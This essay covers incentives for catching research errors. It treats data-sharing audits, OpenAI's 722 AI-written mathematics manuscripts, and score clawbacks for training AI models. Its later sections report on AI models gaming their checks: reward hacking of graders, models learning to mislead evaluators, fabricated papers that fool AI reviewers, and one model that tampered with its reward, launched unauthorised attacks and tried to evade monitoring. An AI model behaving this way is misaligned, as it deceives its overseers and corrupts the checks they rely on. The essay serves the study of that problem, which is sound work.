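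But the sponsor has to check the files themselves, because authors readily promise to share them. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) examined 47,593 papers published after that journal began requiring a statement about data. More authors complied over time, but only about 20% of the statements said that the data were in a public repository, which the journal prefers. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) found that 334 of 487 clinical trials in leading medical journals were published with a declaration that data would be shared. Only two of the datasets were publicly available on a journal website. Patient privacy explains some of this gap, but a sponsor that paid for declarations could still end up without the data.

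*From policy to practice* describes how one funder, ASAP, inspects manuscripts for missing materials. A service called DataSeer reports on what the authors have shared, ASAP's staff point out the gaps, and the authors revise the manuscript. Inspection can work even if it catches missing files only half the time, but the payment for openness then has to be just over 1,000 instead of 500.

Data that have to stay private can still be checked. Ethics committees barred both Wicherts's and Claesen's teams from publishing which authors had shared data, but Wicherts still gave his data to Claesen's team, which let them reproduce his results. A sponsor could likewise give the checker confidential access, so that researchers who work with patients could still earn the full reward.

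Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design suggests another safeguard. They recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A laboratory could put a data manager on a fixed salary in charge of depositing the files. The manager would lose nothing if a checker found an error, so they would have little reason to leave out the file containing it, unless the lead researcher controlled their next contract.

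Open files don't help if the claim is too vague to be wrong. Suppose an author can replace a precise claim with a vague one at no cost, and this cuts the find rate to 30%. A careless author with a vague claim then keeps 9,400 on average after losses, while a careful author with a precise claim keeps 8,600. The sponsor would have to raise the reward for a precise claim from 10,000 to just over 10,830 to make the careful, precise claim the better choice.

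The calculation is easy, but somebody has to decide how testable each claim is. Authors would learn to write claims that were precise and trivial. A flat premium for precision would also penalise exploratory work, which often starts without an exact prediction. It would be fairer for the author and sponsor to agree, before the work begins, on what result would count against the main claim. The sponsor could then set the reward according to how informative the test was, and fund exploratory projects without a clawback. The agreement would make it hard for authors to retreat to a weaker claim after disappointing results, but they could still propose safe questions.

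Unpredictable audits can deal with several forms of concealment at once. Suppose an auditor with full access finds 80% of errors even when the author has tried to hide them. If the author loses the reward only when the auditor finds an error, the sponsor has to audit half of all outputs to make care the author's cheapest choice. If the author also loses the reward for failing to produce the required files, the sponsor has to audit only about one output in 18. At 600 per audit, that adds about 33 per output to the cost of ordinary checks.

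This requires few audits because a missing file is enough to reveal concealment, even if the auditor finds no error. The figure applies only if the auditor always notices the missing file. If the auditor notices half the time, the sponsor has to audit about one output in nine. The sponsor should collect the files when authors submit the work, which is fairer to authors who might later lose their data. It should draw the sample only after it has the files, and from every topic rather than just the famous papers, because authors will otherwise tidy up the outputs they expect it to choose.

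## Who checks research written by AI: OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an AI model it hasn't released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Checking is much slower, and Castillo-Ramirez estimates that confirming every proof in one paper could take weeks. Mathematicians had far more unchecked work than they could read, and nobody had offered to pay them for finding errors in it.

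### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts form 372 groups, each of which can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI put the files on GitHub, where it issues corrections as new versions and keeps the old versions public.

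Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If each group has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. OpenAI says some results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help people estimate how many of the published results are wrong. Suppose the model solved 336 problems and failed on the other 3,664, and OpenAI's screening mistook 1% of the failures for successes. That would add about 37 false results, or about one in ten of the results that passed screening. The real numbers will differ, partly because OpenAI published only results it considered significant. But even strict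 screening can let through many errors when most attempts fail.

### The first corrections

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and fix an outdated citation. The withdrawals and revisions affected 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts.

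EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the repository listed 719 manuscripts on 16 October. An Infobae article dated 29 November still gave three withdrawals. It also cites a report in The Conversation that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose errors invalidated their conclusions, so the number of withdrawals understates the number of serious errors. The repository's version history is a better record than press counts, because OpenAI plans to keep making corrections.

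Accounts differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch, OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit. According to Infobae, Scientific American reported that OpenAI withdrew the manuscripts after experts detected a significant error. Both accounts could be true if an outsider reported the error to OpenAI during the audit.

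A bounty programme would have to establish who found the error first before it paid anyone. An outside expert who reported it first would earn the bounty, but if OpenAI found it first, the company would deserve the smaller penalty for reporting its own mistake. Checkers would need to send their reports to a third party that records when each one arrives. The programme should also pay once for the sign error, not once for each of the three manuscripts it ruined.

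### What the $5 million pays for

On 15 October OpenAI pledged $5 million to an initiative of the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds mathematics and science. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* quotes OpenAI as saying the money will help mathematicians "examine, understand, and build on results produced by AI", including OpenAI's own. The foundation will award the money, which will go to workshops, conferences and special programmes.

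None of these is a reward for finding errors. People at a workshop may well find some, but a mathematician who finds a fatal flaw is not entitled to more money than one who finds nothing. The pledge is part of a joint $15 million commitment of funding and resources by OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation. Some of this will go out through an open call for proposals, so a group of mathematicians could at least apply for money to run a bounty.

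OpenAI's $5 million comes to about $6,900 for each of the 722 manuscripts. That would pay a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year for about six weeks, which might be enough time to check an ordinary paper but isn't enough for the most important ones. Experts usually take months or even years to review a major result before mathematicians accept it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

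An even split would be wasteful anyway, because the manuscripts in a group overlap and a computer has already checked many of the proofs. If all the money went to the 216 main results without a Lean proof, each would get about $23,000, enough to pay a postdoc for nearly five months. But travel and conferences will use up a good part of the money.

Finding mathematicians interested in checking the manuscripts may be harder than finding money to pay them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his specialty. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal proof.

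### Who should bear the cost of checking

Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor, după acuzații de plagiat* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, which has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, objects that mathematicians never asked for this work. Even deciding what to read takes effort. OpenAI's guide to the collection runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just going through the list of abstracts overwhelming.

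Some of the manuscripts are also hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on a problem he loved. The colleague would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. A journal can return a bad manuscript to its author, but once a manuscript is public, anyone who wants to use its result has to check whether it is right.

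OpenAI knew that checking would take a lot of work. It had attempted ten research-level problems in February, and it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

Mathematicians also had good reasons to want the results early. OpenAI had announced in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without naming them, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't check a claim without a proof. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study, then urged AI companies to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing used (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). OpenAI published the results but not its prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's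 *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Many of the results may be valuable. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, said one proof would have won a human author an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics (Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but he thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Early release also helps people working on the same problems, who can stop duplicating the work or look for flaws in it.

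Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. The company could then have released the others in batches as it found paid readers for them. This would have delayed some correct results, but the delay seems worth accepting to know which ones somebody had checked. The present arrangement puts most of the risk on readers, because OpenAI gets the publicity immediately and pays nothing to the person who finds a mistake.

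### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

To formalise a result, someone writes the definitions, the assumptions, the claim and every step of the proof in Lean. The program then checks whether each step follows from what came before. A sign error that breaks an argument, like the one behind the three withdrawals, would make this check fail.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal claim is the one the author meant to prove. If a theorem should cover every whole number above 100, but someone mistakenly types "above 100 and below 10", no number meets the condition. The claim is then trivially true, and Lean accepts a proof of it. Similarly, if a formal definition of "prime number" accidentally includes 1, a theorem about primes may become easier to prove and no longer answer the original question.

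A later OpenAI manuscript, published on 26 October, claims to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm can solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The formal proof in Lean confirms a slightly weaker time bound than the manuscript claims, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis (Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*). Anyone who relies on the manuscript's exact bound still has to check the part Lean didn't confirm by hand.

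Formal proofs don't show whether a result is new, either. In August OpenAI released ten results, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document (noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026)). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the October manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

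Requiring a Lean proof for everything would take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known problem about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI. Most of that code was needed because the proof uses a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. A human checker can catch a mismatch without reading the code, by comparing the formal claim and its definitions with the written theorem. That should take much less time than reading the proof.

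### A thought experiment: OpenAI puts money at stake

OpenAI hasn't offered a bounty or put any money at risk on these manuscripts. If it did both, the rules could depend on how much a computer had already checked.

| Manuscripts | What earns a bounty | When the holding period ends |
|---|---|---|
| About 156 main results with a Lean proof | A formal claim that doesn't match the written one | After an expert has compared the two |
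| About 216 main results without one | A false theorem or a serious gap in its proof | After a paid expert has read the proof and others have had time to object |
| The other 350 manuscripts | An error that undermines a main result | With the main result |

A smaller bounty could cover failures to credit earlier work, since OpenAI presents the manuscripts as solutions to open problems. AI-written reports would still need to include something the adjudicator can test quickly. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the famous results, it called the result a serious hallucination, but an adjudicator couldn't use that verdict on its own.

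Bounties alone would be a poor way to pay the human readers. If a reading costs $6,900, readers find 80% of serious errors, and 5% of the results contain one, the bounty has to be $172,500 for readers to break even. Paying a fee for each reading is simpler. Reading all 216 results once would cost about $1.5 million, less than a third of OpenAI's pledge, and the sponsor could add modest bounties for errors the first reader missed.

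The mathematicians whom OpenAI now asks to organise the study of its results have the right expertise to be adjudicators, but they also have a stake in the results being correct. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls them shepherds. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are organising the review of its supposed disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT. The people in these groups get the credit for explaining the results, so an adjudicator in the group would lose the chance to write a good paper by finding a fatal error. The problem with the advisory panel is that OpenAI set it up, according to Business Standard. A better adjudicator would be a small committee for each field, which the Simons Foundation would pay at the same rate whatever it decided.

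OpenAI would need to stand to lose enough money over errors to make careful checking worthwhile. Suppose that having one expert read a result before release costs $6,900 and cuts the chance of a serious error from 20% to 5%, and that outsiders later find 80% of the remaining errors. OpenAI would then need at least $57,500 at stake on each result, because 0.15 × 0.8 × $57,500 = $6,900. For 216 results, it would have to put about $12.4 million in escrow, held by a third party. If it paid for the expert checks, it would expect to lose only about $500,000 of that deposit and get the rest back. These error rates are guesses, but they show that a serious deposit could be affordable. The model would need a different kind of penalty, because the money lost would be the company's.

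Academic credit is a weaker stake. OpenAI has said it won't seek any for the results it announced on 26 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, so there would be none to revoke. But the company still benefits when people believe its model solved hundreds of open problems. It could agree to call each result "claimed" until the holding period ended, and to announce any serious error as prominently as the result. Journalists might ignore the label, so this would work best alongside the escrow.

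The holding period depends on how fast readers find errors. If paid readers find half of the remaining serious errors every six months, they will have found 80% after about 14 months. If each halving takes two years, the typical delay before a retraction, reaching 80% takes more than four and a half years. A large company can wait that long. A wait of several years seems reasonable for the most famous results, since other mathematicians will build on them.

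Returning the money on a fixed date would work badly for obscure results. If nobody reads a manuscript, five years without a reported error are almost no evidence that it is correct, and OpenAI would get its money back just because the topic was unpopular. The holding period should therefore last until somebody has finished a proper check. If no reader has come forward after two years, the foundation could pay one from the escrow.

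## Turning a later-found error into a penalty for an AI model

Forfeiting money from an escrow account can penalise a developer but not a model, which has no money. A model's *reward* is a score that a training program uses to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A high score makes similar outputs more likely, and a low score makes them less likely. Taking back a reward therefore means changing the score of an old output and training the model on the new score.

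### How relabelling works

Suppose a model writes an analysis and an automatic checker finds nothing wrong with it. The developer stores the analysis with the task, data, code and model version, and gives it a provisional score of 1. The training program updates the model on that score immediately, since waiting for years would stall training. Eight months later, an outside checker reports an error and an adjudicator confirms it. The developer changes the score to 0, and the training program updates the current model on the revised score.

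The second update has to undo the first and also apply the penalty the model should have received. In common training methods, an update pushes the model towards or away from an output with a strength roughly equal to the output's score minus the average score for attempts at the same task. If the average is 0.8, the provisional score of 1 pushed the model towards the flawed analysis with a strength of 0.2. A score of 0 would have pushed it away with a strength of 0.8. The correction therefore needs to push it away with a strength of 1.0, which is 0.2 to undo the first update plus 0.8 for the penalty. This is approximate because the model has changed in the meantime.

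Developers usually replace a model long before a typical retraction would arrive. They can train its successor on the revised score, but this has little effect if the successor would never have written that output. Old errors are more useful for training checkers, because a false step in a proof is false whoever wrote it. A developer could also pair a flawed analysis with its corrected version and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on stored pairs of outputs with one marked as better.

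Confirmed errors are also scarce. If 20% of outputs contain a serious error and checkers find 30% of those errors, 1,000 outputs yield 60 corrections. Once the model becomes more careful and its error rate falls to 5%, 1,000 outputs yield only 15.

Finally, a score for the whole output doesn't show where the work went wrong. An AI agent might take 300 steps to produce a paper, and step 40 might accidentally drop half the sample. A revised score of 0 discourages all 300 steps. With enough data this evens out, because the sound steps also appear in papers that keep their scores, but 60 corrections may not be enough. A bounty programme could require checkers to identify the faulty step, so that the developer can lower the score of that step alone. This won't work for every error, because if the agent never ran a necessary test, there is no single step to penalise.

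### Outputs with no known error

Most errors in this example never get a revised score. The table shows what remains among 1,000 outputs after checkers have finished.

| Error rate | Share of errors found | Outputs with no known error | Of these, wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 940 | 140 | 14.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 840 | 40 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 30% | 985 | 35 | 3.6% |
| 5% | 80% | 960 | 10 | 1.0% |

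In the first row, training rewards all 940 outputs as correct, including the 140 that are wrong. Rewarding a mistake makes the model slightly more likely to repeat it, whereas a researcher whose mistake goes unnoticed may still be more careful next time.

If the developer knows that checkers find 30% of errors, it can count each confirmed error 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33 times. An output with a confirmed error then scores 1 − 3.33 = −2.33, and every other output scores 1. The average is 0.80 for careless work and 0.95 for careful work, the same as if checkers had found every error. This works like Becker's larger fine, but a score can be as low as the developer likes, so the penalty isn't limited by what a producer can afford. The disadvantage is that the scores are noisier, so the developer needs nearly four times as many outputs to tell careful from careless work as it would if checkers found every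 error.

The correction also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose half of them are coding slips, which checkers find 50% of the time, and half are omissions, which they find 10% of the time. The overall detection rate is still 30%, but the average penalty is now 1.67 for a slip and only 0.33 for an omission. Training would therefore favour replacing slips with omissions.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable graders, reports that the harm from wrong scores depends on whether the model can exploit them. In one experiment it covers, the false labels matched the model's own wrong answers, and the model's final result on a mathematics benchmark was 9 points lower when every label was false. Training went much worse when a model could trigger a false "correct" at will. One AI judge was easily fooled by phrases that typically introduce an argument,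 and 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that training is robust to errors in the rewards. Its experiments used cheap AI graders during training and stronger ones to assess the results. The stronger graders may share some of the cheap ones' biases, as the paper acknowledges, so both could overlook the same faults.

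The two papers are compatible, because random errors mostly add noise, while training can teach a model to keep making a repeatable error. A developer with 140 undetected errors should therefore worry most if the errors have something in common.

### Showing the consequences before the score

One way to shorten the delay is to simulate what would happen if someone relied on the output. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise users such as shoppers. A customer might want an 8K television, but only the chatbot has access to information about which televisions are 8K.

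The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on ratings that evaluators give right after a conversation. In the new method, the evaluator learns the outcome before rating the conversation, such as whether the television the customer bought has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues used a larger language model to play the customer, simulate the outcome and give the feedback.

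When feedback was immediate, the chatbot's ratings rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When feedback came after the simulated outcome, both ratings and benefits rose.

The team then tested trained chatbots on 200 people, who learned whether a product met their requirements only after deciding whether to buy it.

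| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so they gave no sign that one chatbot was misleading people. Journal acceptance may be a similarly poor guide to whether a paper is right.

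Simulation also supplies plenty of data. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. A developer that waited for confirmed errors, at a rate of 6% of outputs, would need about 167,000 outputs to get as many.

The consequences of research are much harder to simulate. The shopping experiment had a table of product features that always supplied the right answer, but nobody has such a table for an unproven theorem or a new drug. The nearest equivalent is to test the result before scoring it, by rerunning the code or checking the claim against data the model never saw. This would catch errors whose consequences appear quickly, but not those whose consequences take years to appear.

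Scoring a model on what happens later can also create new problems. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for writing valid tests and for passing them. It learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured score was high while its programs did badly on better, hidden tests.

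In MONA, the reward for each step is only that step's score plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, so the model no longer gains from an easy test that helps it at the next step. The model's measured score was lower than with ordinary training, but its programs were much better. Farquhar and colleagues report that the problem can return if the overseer's approval depends on observed outcomes.

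If an AI agent's clawback score depends on whether anyone finds an error within a year, training could favour topics or datasets that few people can check. Liang's method avoids this as long as the simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the customer. Random audits would also help, provided the agent can't influence what gets sampled or what the auditor can access.

A model trained with MONA learns only strategies that an overseer expects to work, so it may miss better but unfamiliar methods. MONA also can't stop a model from misleading the overseer in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the risks it prevents are still limited.

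### A verifier that loses points for invented faults

Another way to shorten the delay is to train a checker alongside the producer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their *verifier* is a language model that lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

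At first the verifier's reward depended mainly on how close its score came to a human expert's, so it could invent faults in a flawed proof and still be rewarded for giving the right score. The team trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The new reward multiplied the score's accuracy by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score backed by invented faults earned little or nothing.

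This works like an error bounty with a penalty for false reports. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and its verdicts had been part of the verifier's reward, so 0.96 may overstate the quality.

The model that writes the proofs also assesses its own work. Its total reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the self-assessment's score. The self-assessment's score depends on how close the model's verdict is to the verifier's and whether the faults the model lists are real.

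| Proof | The model's own verdict | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Correct | 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Fundamentally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Correct | 0 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting an error than for denying it, and the highest reward for avoiding it. A research funder could aim for the same order when it decides how much to reduce the penalty for researchers who report their own mistakes. The incentive was necessary because when Shao and colleagues simply prompted the model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

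As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and the team started labelling new proofs automatically. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults in any attempt, the proof counted as correct. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

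Counting a proof as correct because nobody found a fault raises the labelling problem again, though repeated checks reduce it. Suppose 20% of proofs are wrong and each check independently finds 30% of errors. After eight checks, 1.4% of the proofs with no known error are wrong. But if the verifier cannot detect 40% of the errors, that share stays above 9.1% however many checks it runs. Shao and colleagues found that their automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which suggests that the verifier did not consistently miss a large share of the errors on these problems.

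Experts also graded the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that the method improves proofs, at least for competition problems, which people know how to solve and grade. Research is harder to grade because experts may miss the same errors as the verifier.

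A verifier can also lose its incentive to look for errors when they become rare. If 5% of proofs are fundamentally flawed, a verifier that calls every proof correct receives an average reward of 0.95 for its scores. Its training therefore needs a steady supply of flawed proofs, just as human checkers may need planted errors.

### Do models learn care or persuasion?

A model that acts to get a checker's approval can make its work correct or only make it look correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models to answer questions and write programs using an imperfect reward. The models learned to persuade human evaluators that their work was correct even when it was wrong.

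The team then repeated the training with a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to explain its answers well, and its explanations left many evaluators unsure. An AI system trained only to be right could therefore be expensive to check, because adjudicators would struggle to confirm even its correct results.

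Training can also reward work that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that fooled it. The sneaky solutions served as planted errors, and the verifiers became harder to fool.

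People with limited time then judged the solutions. As training went on, their accuracy rose on the helpful prover's solutions and fell on the sneaky prover's. So the same method can teach a model to be clear or to deceive, depending on whether its solutions also have to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues could tell which solutions were correct, but a developer that counts all 940 outputs with no known error as correct can't tell which of them are wrong, so it would reward a convincing mistake as if it came from a helpful prover.

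A more recent example is *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. An exact verifier measured the true quality of each explanation. When this verifier also supplied the training reward, quality rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. When the reward came from a weaker verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient, the weaker verifier's score reached 0.940, but true quality fell to 0.667.

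The model had learned to cite too many features. In one case it listed eight when three determined the decision, and a list that long was almost certain to be sufficient. A research agent could similarly learn to add so many checks and qualifications that it always satisfies a reviewer's list of requirements. But an imperfect checker doesn't always have this effect. With a language model as the judge, true quality rose to 0.865, nearly as high as with the exact verifier.

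These results all come from training, but *BadScientist* (2025) studies a different danger, which needs no special training. An AI agent given a set of manipulation strategies wrote fabricated papers that could get past AI reviewers based on OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. A person who wants to deceive such reviewers can therefore use AI to do it, but the study doesn't show that a model would learn to fabricate papers by itself. Newer reviewers may also be harder to fool.

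### One checker used a million times

During training, a model may face the same AI checker many thousands of times, whereas a human author might face the same reviewer two or three times in a career. The model can therefore learn to score well reliably by exploiting even a mistake that the checker rarely makes.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training reinforces a trick only if the model tries it and the judge rewards it. Testing the judge alone is therefore not enough, because the judge may have a serious weakness that the model never finds. The researchers measure how often a judge accepts each of 14 kinds of bad answer and how often the model produces each kind before training. A developer could do the same with known research errors and start by fixing those that the model often makes and the checker often misses.

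During training for *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex strings of code into its answers. These overwhelmed the AI judge, which then accepted wrong answers. Adding a second, general check of the answer's style stopped this. But the developers had to notice the problem first, and a subtle error in a data analysis would be much harder to spot than irrelevant code.

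A better checker also reduces the problem, but doesn't end it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using graders that decided which items on a list each answer satisfied. The weak grader agreed with a separate panel of AI judges on 76 to 82% of decisions, and the strong one on 92%. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best result, 0.293, at step 200, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. But the panel still rejected some of the items for which the strong grader had newly given credit.

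Using several different checkers reduces what a model can gain from errors in any one checker's blind spot. Suppose each checker finds 80% of errors outside its blind spot and none inside it. With a single checker, an error in the blind spot always scores as well as correct work. If the developer picks one of three checkers at random each time, and their blind spots don't overlap, every error has at least a 53% chance of being found (2/3 × 0.8 for an error in one checker's blind spot). Checkers built on similar models will probably share some blind spots, so at least one should work differently, for example by rerunning the code instead of reading the paper.

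The developer should also keep one checker out of training. Its verdicts never become rewards, so a growing gap between its scores and those of the training checkers is a warning that the model may be learning to fool them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the weak verifier's score of 0.940 would have looked like a success without the exact verifier's 0.667. A held-out checker becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between models. If a developer trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score, that version may just be the one that fools the checker. People should therefore audit a fresh sample of outputs before release.

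### Can a future penalty deter a model?

Deferring a researcher's pay works because the researcher thinks about the money while doing the work. Whether a model does anything similar is disputed.

On one view, rewards only strengthen whatever behaviour came before them, and the model doesn't have to want the reward or know that it exists. Much of what looks like reward-seeking fits this view. For example, a model that writes the expected answers directly into a program to pass its tests has found an unintended solution, but that doesn't show that it cares about its score. If this view is right, a future penalty has no effect on the model until the developer applies it, and deferring a reward or penalty only delays its effect.

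On the other view, models can learn to aim at the reward itself. A language model has learned about training and grading from text before it receives any rewards, so it can work out what a grader is likely to want. If aiming for that earns higher scores, training will strengthen the tendency.

The best evidence for this comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set implied that graders reward a certain programming style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative, and the other set implied the reverse. If the model follows its grader, each copy should write in the style that its documents implied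 graders reward.

The team ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, while their response to other authorities changed little. In a test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a far larger effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

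A model's beliefs about grading can therefore change how honestly it behaves, so deterrence is at least possible. But the documents described what graders reward, not a penalty that might arrive a year later. Højmark and colleagues also warn that punishing bad behaviour may only change a model's beliefs about what earns a reward. A model that loses points for errors checkers find could learn to avoid that kind of error, or it could learn which kinds checkers miss.

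Even a model that seeks reward may not care about a penalty that comes much later. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes models that want a high score for their current task (an "episode" of training) from models that also want high scores in other episodes, perhaps for every copy of themselves.

| What drives the model | Effect of a penalty announced in advance | What this means for deferral |
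|---|---|---|
| Habits formed by past rewards | Little more than an ordinary instruction to be careful | No deterrence, and slower learning |
| The score for its current task | More care or more concealment, if the model believes the announcement | The revised score must still apply to that task |
| Scores in other episodes too | Similar, but the penalty can fall on later copies | Possible deterrence, but copies may cover up for each other |

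The post tentatively estimates that a reward-seeking model in the near future has a 55% chance of caring only about the current task and a 45% chance of having wider concerns. The 45% includes a 25% chance that the model deliberately hides those concerns to stop training from removing them. These are one writer's guesses, and they don't cover how likely a model is to seek reward.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model that Anthropic's researchers trained on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode, so a penalty applied to its successor would probably not have deterred it. A penalty for the current task might have encouraged it to attack the checker.

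Models that care about more than their current task might respond to a penalty for their successors, but they would be harder to check. In the LessWrong post's example, a model must report honestly, in a separate episode, whether it cheated on an earlier task. If it cares about future scores, it may keep quiet so that the developer doesn't remove the opportunity to cheat. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't rely on copies of a model to find each other's errors.

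Højmark's method could test deterrence directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents implying that graders revise scores after a year, and another on documents implying that scores are final. Both copies would do the same research tasks, and full audits like those proposed for grants would show whether the first copy made fewer errors or just left out more files. Without such evidence, developers should correct a model's scores as soon as they have a reliable check, and reserve long holding periods for people and companies.
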